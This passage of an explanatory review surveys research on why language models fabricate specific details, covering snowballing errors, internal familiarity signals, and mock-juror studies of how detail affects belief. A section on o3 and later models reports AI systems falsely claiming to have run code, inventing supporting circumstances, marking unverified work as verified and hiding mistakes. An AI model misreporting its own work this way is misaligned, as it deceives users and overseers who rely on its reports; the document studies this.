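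The remaining premise is that pretraining text usually states facts precisely. This is plausible because someone who doesn't know a person's birthday will normally leave it out rather than write that it was in autumn. The studies closest to testing this premise look at what models tend to write.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested Pythia, a family of pretrained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". Some sentences used real names, and others used invented names that rarely or never occurred in the training text. Two of the models, with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, wrote their own completions, which were overwhelmingly specific even for invented names.

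Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to wrong specific completions and correct generic ones, such as "a region in his country". Smaller models gave the generic completions higher probabilities, while larger models favored the specific ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have learned the specific style of online text such as Wikipedia and news, but they did not measure how specific that text is. Awkward wording in some generic completions may also have contributed to the result. People rarely write that someone "was born in his birthplace", so a model could give that phrase a low probability without favoring precise completions in general.

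Earlier evidence is weaker. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-2 and four BERT-type models would complete "Toronto is located in" with "Ontario" or "Canada". Over more than 20,000 such choices, the models preferred the more specific answer only about 60% of the time. The preference varied with the kind of fact, and GPT-2 chose the more specific answer for 60% of birthplaces and 48% of locations. When the researchers hid the name of the place, leaving only "is located in", GPT-2's figure for locations fell to 11%. They link such differences to how text usually describes each kind of fact.

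These results are compatible with those of Srinivas and colleagues, who counted any named place as specific. "Canada" would count as specific in their study, but Huang and colleagues treated it as the vaguer choice. A large model may strongly prefer a name to a general description without much preferring a province to a country. Neither study tested dates.

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked finished chat models when prominent people were born and died, then checked whether the answers would have been correct if made less specific, usually by keeping only the year.

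| Model | Correct as given | Correct when cut back | Cut back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% | Century |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | Year |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | Year |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | Year |

In about 36% of Ministral's answers, the year was right but the rest of the date was wrong or more exact than the reference data could confirm. Gemma dated the film director David Lean's death to 20 April 1991, but he died on 16 April. In 20 further attempts it always gave April 1991, so its consistent knowledge extended only to the month.

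The figures show that these models are more precise by default than their knowledge supports, at least about people famous enough to appear often in training text. They do not show what causes this precision, because post-training could also encourage exact dates.

A direct test of the premise would count how often the training text gives a date, a year or only a rough period. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could help, since it estimates how specific a passage is without a reference answer. The paper uses it to compare questions, reference answers and model outputs on four question-answering benchmarks.

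## Why do the invented details agree with each other?

The details in the false story that Robby Starbuck shot a man all fit together, from the argument over a parking space to the guilty plea. A model can produce such agreement without any facts because it generates each token based on all the preceding text, including its own false statements.

Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. For a prompt *x*, the model draws the token at position *t* from the distribution

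p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already produced. Nothing in the formula marks whether those earlier tokens were true. A guess from a moment ago can shape the next token just as a correctly recalled fact can.

### An imaginary official

Suppose someone asks about Tomas Verrel, an imaginary former harbour commissioner, and the model begins with "Verrel was investigated". It might continue like this:

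| What text of this kind usually gives next | The model's choice | What becomes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| An investigating body | "by the state auditor" | A prison sentence, which auditors cannot impose |
| A year | "in 2016" | Any outcome before 2016 |
| A subject | "over dredging contracts" | A scandal unrelated to the harbour |
| An outcome | "and resigned the following year" | Verrel still being in office |

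The model can produce a consistent account by guessing each detail in turn, without needing to plan the story in advance. If it had generated "the FBI" instead of "the auditor", the later details would probably have included an indictment, a plea and a sentencing.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same process in terms of learned associations between pieces of text. A false statement in the context makes further false statements more likely, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

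The agreement between such details is therefore poor evidence that they are true. Three witnesses who have never met provide stronger evidence when they give the same year, but the details in one answer are more like a single witness's story, because the model generated the later ones to fit the earlier ones. Separate conversations normally share no text, so invented details are freer to differ between them, as the stories about Starbuck's fictional accuser "Emily" did. Asking again in a new conversation can expose some inventions that rereading the first answer would not, although other errors recur every time.

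### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether a wrong answer leads a model to make further false statements in its support. They gave GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Within each set, every question had the same correct answer, and a model that gave the other answer would need a specific falsehood to justify it. The researchers then asked the same model about that falsehood in a new conversation. These are GPT-4's results:

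| Question | Correct answer | Falsehood needed to justify the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Falsehoods recognised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Yes | A factor | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | No | A senator who did | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | No | A flight that is not on the list | 88.4% | 94.3% |

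On average, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false justifications and ChatGPT recognised 67%, but ChatGPT recognised only 37% of its false factorisations.

One answer from GPT-4 shows how an invented detail can reconcile a true fact with a false claim. Researchers asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. It gave his Senate terms and his degree from Bowdoin College, then falsely added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. When the researchers asked separately whether Hale's college was Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered no, it was Bowdoin.

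Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models answering before working the problem out. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and this type of network cannot solve such problems in a single step once they are large enough. The rest of the answer then had to fit the first word. Training may contribute, because a model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

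The results show that a model may state a false detail that it would reject if asked directly, so ignorance is not the only source of such details. However, the recognition rates may be somewhat too high. In the test with prime numbers, the correct reply to every follow-up question was "No", so a model that tended to say "No" would have seemed to recognise its errors. The researchers also chose questions they expected to cause snowballing, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

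Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced GPT-4's average error rate from 83% to 4%, and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. Snowballing still occurred in the answers that remained wrong. GPT-4 gave 58 of these, and 55 contained a claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, usually without being asked. This keeps them from committing to "Yes" or "No" too early, but they also continue from the working, so an error in it can have the same effect as a wrong early answer.

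Reasoning models handled errors better in some tests. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with many turns and found that they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on avoided it, even when all their previous answers were wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models on tasks requiring step-by-step calculation. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate (58.4% against 54.1%).

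Models seem to find it harder to recover from an error when it is inside their reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models were almost perfect at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. When the inserted thoughts were short, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which a model reconsidered its reasoning and reinforced a false claim.

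Warnings may not help much either. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a failed attempt at a problem before trying it themselves. Their solutions resembled the failed one, and most models remained biased towards it even when the prompt labelled it as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open-weight models and weaker in frontier models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered science questions after seeing wrong answers. More than 75% of their incorrect answers repeated one they had seen. Seeing an answer, right or wrong, also made the models more confident.

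Most of these experiments used puzzles or exam questions, where a model can find a mistake by redoing the work. It can't work out the year of an investigation that way, so the gains on puzzles may not carry over to invented facts. The closest evidence comes from Jung and Gonen, who tested models on invented events, places and works. When GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning setting was raised from low to medium, the share of responses that supplied a date fell from 56% to 38%, and the share that supplied a location fell from 80% to 68%. These figures cover only the responses that reached a final answer, because the model often ran out of space at the higher setting.

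### False details in the question

The first falsehood can also come from the user, so researchers can control exactly which false premise the model starts with.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Some premises were useless for the calculation. When a question asking for a total in dollars included "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. Other premises supplied the missing number. When the added premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated $42 and did not mention that the original problem gave no price.

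Four models identified the question as unanswerable less often when the premise was usable, by 8 to 30 percentage points. For the smallest Gemma model, the rate fell from 85% to 55% when the premise concerned a person in the problem. For a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, it fell from 91% to 79%.

Accepting the price is not necessarily a mistake. People often ask "what if" questions, and Madiraju notes that the models in the main experiment had no instructions to reject premises that the user introduced. In some answers to questions about a reading passage, however, a model introduced the user's invented premise with the words "The passage states", which is harder to defend because it also gives the false claim a false source.

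A further test, on the smallest Gemma model only, used errors that the model could have checked. Madiraju either deleted a number from the middle of a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. The model reached the right answer 77.5% of the time when the number was missing, but 22.5% of the time when it was wrong. Across all positions in the solution, it flagged the wrong number in 34% of cases. A model may try to work out a missing number but continue from a wrong one that is already there.

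False context also affects larger models. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models questions on science and programming with either true or false background information. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false information. For GPT-5.2 it was 16.9 points lower, at 44.7% against 61.6%. It was relatively rare for a model to identify the falsehood, correct it and reach the right answer. The comparison was with helpful true information rather than none, so part of the difference may come from losing that help.

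Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated more about invented technical terms when asked why something had its name, what its advantages were or what it resembled than when asked for a date or place. They suggest that open-ended questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. In medicine, the type of fabrication may matter as much as its frequency. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 45 orthodontics questions that named something non-existent. They graded false elaborations by severity, because a clinician would act differently on an invented treatment protocol than on an invented citation.

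### Do errors become more common later in an answer?

If each false statement led to more, errors should accumulate as an answer gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. About 94.5% of the atomic claims were correct in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. For topics other than people, accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

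To test whether early errors were responsible, the researchers altered the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The first sentence's accuracy fell from 97% to 83%, but the accuracy of the rest barely changed, at 91.2% after the altered sentence and 90.8% after the original.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the amount of preceding text affected accuracy. A 200-word section on the person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life. Accuracy depended instead on how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic. When it wrote 200 words on each of two topics, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than when it wrote 400 words on each. They conclude that this is mainly because the model uses up the facts it has learned well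 and then includes less certain ones.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, disagrees that the cause is mainly missing knowledge. In the Qwen3 family of open models, a claim was more likely to be false if the previous one was:

| | Smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False after a supported claim | 74% | 29% |
| False after an unsupported claim | About 80% | About 50% |
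| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

This pattern alone does not show that one error causes the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same subject, and the model may know little about it. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while models were writing. A stronger model scored possible next tokens, and the intervention reduced the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually much or unusually little, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Intervening only between one false claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is better evidence of a causal link, although the method relies on the stronger model's knowledge to decide what to change.

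Larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones on the same benchmark, though the paper's title could suggest the opposite. On one set of long answers, the share of false claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model.

The two studies used different models and looked at different kinds of error. Little else in a biography depends on whether Harrison Ford was born in 1942 or 1943, so a false birth year leads to few other false details. A false claim that someone was investigated calls for an investigating body and an outcome, which would also be false. Repeating the altered-sentence experiment with claims of this second kind would better test how a story like Starbuck's develops, but nobody seems to have done it.

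Errors also become more common later in many summaries, even though the model has the source document in its context. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported each one. For Llama 3.1 8B summarising documents of about 3,000 tokens, the score fell steadily from 0.75 in the first part to 0.58 in the last. Mistral 7B did not show this decline. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, so the decline does not come simply from how people structure summaries.

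Yang and colleagues suggest that the models attend increasingly to their own text and less to the document. Measured attention differed between Llama and Mistral in a way that fits this explanation, but comparing so few models cannot establish the cause. Summarising the document in separate chunks and merging the results nearly eliminated Llama's drop at the end. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports a similar rise in errors when models describe images, and also suggests context as a possible cause beyond length.

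In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones, and checking length alone often detected errors as well as more complex methods did. But shortening an answer would not make its core claim true.

### False answers as stories

Details that fit together can make a false answer read like a story. *Confabulation* tested this by scoring the "narrativity" of responses in three collections of dialogue. The score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is a story, as estimated by a classifier trained on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not.

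| Dataset | Who wrote the false responses | False | Partly false | Not false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

False responses had the highest average in all three. In FaithDial, they also generally scored higher than the versions that annotators had corrected.

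The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome changes with another quantity. Across 43,842 responses, the coefficient for narrativity was 0.631, with a standard error of 0.059, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak, since raising the narrativity score from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the predicted probability that a response is false or partly false only from about 66% to 68%.

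This correlation has several possible explanations besides a tendency of models to tell stories. People wrote the responses in FaithDial, the largest dataset, and the difference for ChatGPT's responses in HaluEval was only 0.017. The "not false" group in FaithDial also included generic and uncooperative replies, which would not read like stories even if accuracy were unrelated to narrativity. The regression did not control for response length or amount of detail, so it does not show that adding supporting detail raises narrativity, or that models invent details to tell a better story.

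More story-like responses also scored higher on coherence, but narrativity accounted for very little of the variation (pseudo-R² of 0.004). The researchers do not claim that it causes coherence.

*Confabulation* nevertheless argues that confabulation has value. People use stories to make sense of incomplete information, to persuade and to explain complex ideas, and patients may use them to make sense of an illness. The paper warns that removing a model's tendency to confabulate could also remove its ability to communicate in this way. This is a reasonable argument for preserving storytelling in fiction or brainstorming, but it is less persuasive for factual answers, because a true account can also be a good story. The paper did not test whether people benefit from false but story-like answers, and it calls for experiments with human participants.

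A coherent story can also make a falsehood harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false facts through a series of AI agents, each working from the previous one's text. The false facts began as statements that a checker could look up and ended as part of a polished conclusion. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages. Checking at each handover rather than only at the end, using the same tools, reduced the share of false facts that survived by 42.2 percentage points.

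## Does the model register that it is inventing?

Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 showed that a model can generate a false detail that it identifies as false when asked separately. It is less clear whether anything inside the model marks the detail as invented as the model generates it, which matters for explaining why the model includes it.

There are three main explanations for the added detail. The first is imitation. Reports of convictions usually include dates, agencies and the sentence imposed, so a model writing such a report will supply them whether or not the conviction happened. The second is that the model learned in post-training that people prefer detailed answers. The third is deception, in which the model has an internal signal that the claim is false and adds detail so that people will believe it.

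| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Base models invent the same kinds of detail, in the amounts usual for that kind of text | Invented detail appears mainly after training on human ratings |
| Approval | Detail increases with such training and falls when the ratings stop favouring it | Base models already add just as much |
| Deception | A signal marks the claim as false, and the model adds detail because of it | Invented and remembered claims look the same inside the model |

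Finding a signal inside the model that a claim is false would not be enough to show deception, because the model might not use that signal. Researchers would also need evidence that the signal leads the model to add supporting detail, such as written reasoning that includes a plan to mislead the reader. The explanations can combine, since human approval could strengthen a habit the model first learned by imitation.

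Imitation can produce unrequested detail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format. The model wrote "Pickleball" and added that this is a paddle sport combining elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. No user had asked a question, so there was nobody to satisfy or mislead. However, Haiku had already been through post-training, so the added detail may not come from imitation alone.

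### Recognising a name

If a model can tell that a name is unfamiliar, it has at least some of the information it needs to avoid inventing facts about it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this information in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

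The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men".

These features affected whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused almost every question. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model, so pretraining had already produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and post-training seems to have put it to use.

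Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced its steps:

1. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

Haiku says Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

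The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, more weakly than Jordan's did but enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, Haiku eventually declined to answer.

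This could explain why invented detail is more common for people who are somewhat well known, such as Robby Starbuck. But Lindsey and colleagues studied how answers begin, so their results don't show whether the model runs a similar test before each later detail, such as a year. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

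*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Polish language model family Bielik, separates recognising a name from being right about it. Even in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier reading internal activity could distinguish famous names from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet the models almost never refused to answer. The signal tracks how familiar a name is rather than whether the person exists, so obscure real people score much like fabricated ones. Under the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 famous ones.

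Models therefore differ in whether they act on unfamiliarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes the same divide in a panel of models, some of which often declined to describe unfamiliar people while others always produced a confident biography. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can alter a model's internal activity to suppress abstention as easily as to induce it.

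### Signals that are too weak or too late

A signal may also push the model towards abstaining, but too weakly to stop it from answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for a token that would begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". The difference predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

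The difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The order of processing seems to be partly responsible. A token passes through a model's layers in sequence, and Nguyen and colleagues found that components favouring an answer generally act in earlier layers than those favouring abstention. The later components often fail to override the earlier ones. Moderately strengthening the later components reduced unsupported answers by about a third, but it also raised the rate of wrongful abstention from 32% to 41.5%. A small classifier that read the relevant components directly made the right decision 81% of the time, compared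 with 69% for the models' own preference. The models therefore contained more information about unanswerability than they used.

This is evidence against a simple form of the deception explanation. If a model answers because a stronger signal overrode a weak one, the weak signal is not what makes it add detail. But Nguyen and colleagues did not study false answers to answerable questions, and their measurement stops before the first word of the answer, so it cannot show what happens at the third or fourth invented detail.

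Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, measured activity on the words of the answer. They found that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, its basic computing units, could help predict whether an answer was false. In Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using these neurons correctly judged 83.6% of trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one using randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, it was right 95.9% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, accuracy on invented things was 43.1%, worse than with random neurons.

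When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers under criticism and follow harmful instructions. The researchers interpret the neurons as promoting over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Training on human ratings may have strengthened the neurons' effect, as the approval explanation would suggest, but it cannot have created the signal, because the same neurons predicted false answers in the base models, before any such training.

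A later check, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict false answers and that suppressing them as a group changes accuracy. It did not support the stronger claim that the behaviour is located in these particular neurons. The selection method picks representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and it picked no single neuron for all three question sets.

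### False answers that look like knowledge

Internal signals are much less useful when a false answer comes from a real association. A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, and the same association helps it answer other questions about Obama correctly.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether the two kinds of answer look different inside a model. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions a lot, the answer depended on associations with the name. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

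| | Correct answers | False, based on an association | False, with no strong association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC for telling them from correct answers | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to refuse them | – | 33% | 82% |

Detectors were reliable for guesses about unfamiliar subjects but close to chance for some of the association-based errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the result is true. Association-based errors made up 16% of all errors but were more common for popular subjects. If Google's system did confuse James Keene with the suspected killer he informed on, that was probably an association-based error.

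Whether a model registers that it is inventing a detail may also depend on the type of detail. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about invented subjects, such as which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to. For some kinds of fact, one simple mathematical rule inside the model approximately connects subjects to their answers. The paper's hypothesis is that such a rule makes it easy to produce a plausible answer for a subject the model has never encountered, which makes the gap in its knowledge harder to detect. Consistent with this, invented answers were more often plausible for kinds of fact that fit such a rule well.

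Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess without any need to examine the model's internals, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy, a common measure of such disagreement, is high when the sampled answers vary widely in meaning. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. It also did little better than chance in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of about 0.53, though their task was to identify unanswerable questions rather than false answers.

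Models can be highly certain of a false answer even when they are able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and looked at the cases where the model answered wrongly. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy.

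Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Post-training made this worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about a fifth of the chat version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The same high-certainty mistakes recurred across settings far more often than chance would predict, so they were not just noise. *HACK* (2025) likewise treats knowledge and certainty as separate dimensions of a false answer, since a model can be certain and wrong whether or not the right answer is available to it.

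These studies scored short answers, usually a single name or date. Some methods use internal signals to make an answer less specific. But a signal that works for a birthplace given alone may not work for the sixth detail in a story, where the earlier false details have made the next one likely.

### The case of o3

A model can also invent details about its own actions. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In these tests, o3 had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code.

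In one conversation, o3 presented a large number as a prime and claimed to have generated and tested it with a program. The number was not prime, and when the user objected, o3 blamed a mistake in copying the result. In another, it claimed to have run its calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. The laptop is the same kind of supporting detail as the handgun in the story about Starbuck.

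Imitation explains the laptop quite well, because programmers who write about running code own laptops. Transluce also pointed to a cause specific to reasoning models. OpenAI's system discarded o3's reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, the model no longer had a record of that reasoning. It could admit this or make up a plausible history. Outsiders could not read o3's full reasoning, so they could not tell from the conversations whether it had planned to mislead anyone.

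OpenAI reported that o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, but had twice the hallucination rate (33% against 16%) (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones.

The best evidence of deception comes from models whose reasoning is visible. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller model, for the output of a short program that factors 6,340,427. They told it to follow every step exactly and then report whether it had skipped any. The number is prime, so an honest run by hand would take about 2,500 trial divisions. They write that on certain difficult requests like this, a reasoning model's working frequently reveals intentional deception, whereas a false answer alone could equally come from hallucination or a wish to please the user. The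 reasoning is useful evidence in such cases because it records what the model has just done, but there is no such record to compare with the answer when a model gives a false date from 2002.

Later models still make false claims about their own work. According to Forkast, a news site, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to state that an equation had been "computed and verified" when it had not. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data. All six came from training or testing in the previous six months, according to the Swedish news report *Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026). OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on deceiving users and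 on a broken search tool. These cases do not show whether the behaviour is more or less common than in o3.

Models can often admit an invention afterwards if developers train them to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests:

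| | Admitted hallucinating | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers where it had not. Its confessions therefore gave information about which answers were invented, though the model was also biased towards confessing. They do not show that this information influenced the original answers, since the model could have worked it out on rereading them. The researchers also caution that a model will not confess to an error it does not detect.

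### Lying, bullshit or confabulation

Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished it from bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

Despite its title, *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that confident fabrication by language models is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense rather than lying. Training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, so the model learns to give a good impression whether or not it has evidence. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" and maintains that bullshit requires no intention. Even a model with well-calibrated confidence, DeVilling argues, can mislead readers by stating an uncertain answer without qualification. The paper is conceptual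 and presents no new data.

But the claim that truth plays no part in the reward is too strong. Developers train models to decline questions they cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples of such refusals in Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucination, and the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Training on preferences also cannot be the whole cause if the neurons that Gao and colleagues identified already predict false answers in base models.

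Another objection is that "bullshit" is too mild. The blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, calls o3 a liar and quotes a user who complained that the model tried to sneak fabricated information into email drafts. One argument for the word "lying" is that "hallucination" covers both falsehoods that the model's own reasoning contradicts and those that nothing in the model contradicts, and the two need different remedies.

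Each word fits some of the evidence. "Confabulation" suits a false answer that looks like genuine recall inside the model, such as that Obama was born in Chicago. "Bullshit" suits an answer about an unfamiliar name when the model has an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, but the signal has too little effect on what it writes. "Lying" requires evidence that the model represented the claim as false and made it in order to mislead. Visible reasoning has provided such evidence for some claims models make about their own work, but none of these studies provides it for the invented dates, officials and penalties that accompany a false claim about someone else.

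## Does detail make people believe a statement?

An invented detail does more harm if it makes people believe the claim it accompanies. Most research on whether detail does this concerns human speakers, particularly witnesses in court, because jurors often have to choose between two people who contradict each other. In the experiments, mock jurors, usually students, read a summary of a trial and then give a verdict or rate the witnesses.

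### Witnesses who remember trivial things

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave mock jurors a civil case about a car that had hit a pedestrian. The jurors' judgments of each side's credibility and share of the negligence depended partly on which side gave the more detailed account. In a second case, about a robbery and a murder, the amount of detail the prosecution's witness gave affected judgments of guilt. Some jurors reasoned that a witness who gave more detail had a better memory of both the details and the culprit.

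The same two psychologists followed this up in 1989, using plainly trivial details. *Detailed information mitigates confidence inflation* (Iida, Itsukushima and Mah, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which the witnesses for the prosecution and the defence each mentioned either "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" or just "a few store items". In some versions the suspect had picked up the items, and in others a boy with no part in the crime had bought them.

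More detail made the suspect seem more likely to be guilty and the witness more credible. Judgments of guilt were affected by details about the suspect when the defence's witness was specific, and by details about the boy when the defence's witness was vague.

The second experiment, which Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, had the more striking result. The prosecution's witness was sure the defendant had committed the crime, and the defence's witness was sure he had not. The prosecution's witness always said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". Depending on the version, the defence's witness either used the same words or named the Milk Duds and the Diet Pepsi.

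In one version of the trial, nobody asked the prosecution's witness whether she remembered the items, and the defence witness's extra detail had no statistically significant effect on judgments of guilt. In the other version, someone asked her and she said she could not remember them. Of the mock jurors who read this version, 47% voted to convict when the defence witness was vague, compared with 6% when the defence witness named the items.

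Bell attributes the difference to what the mock jurors inferred about the witnesses' memories. They judged that the defence's witness remembered the culprit's face better when that witness named the items. Once the other witness had admitted to forgetting them, jurors had a reason to prefer one account over the other.

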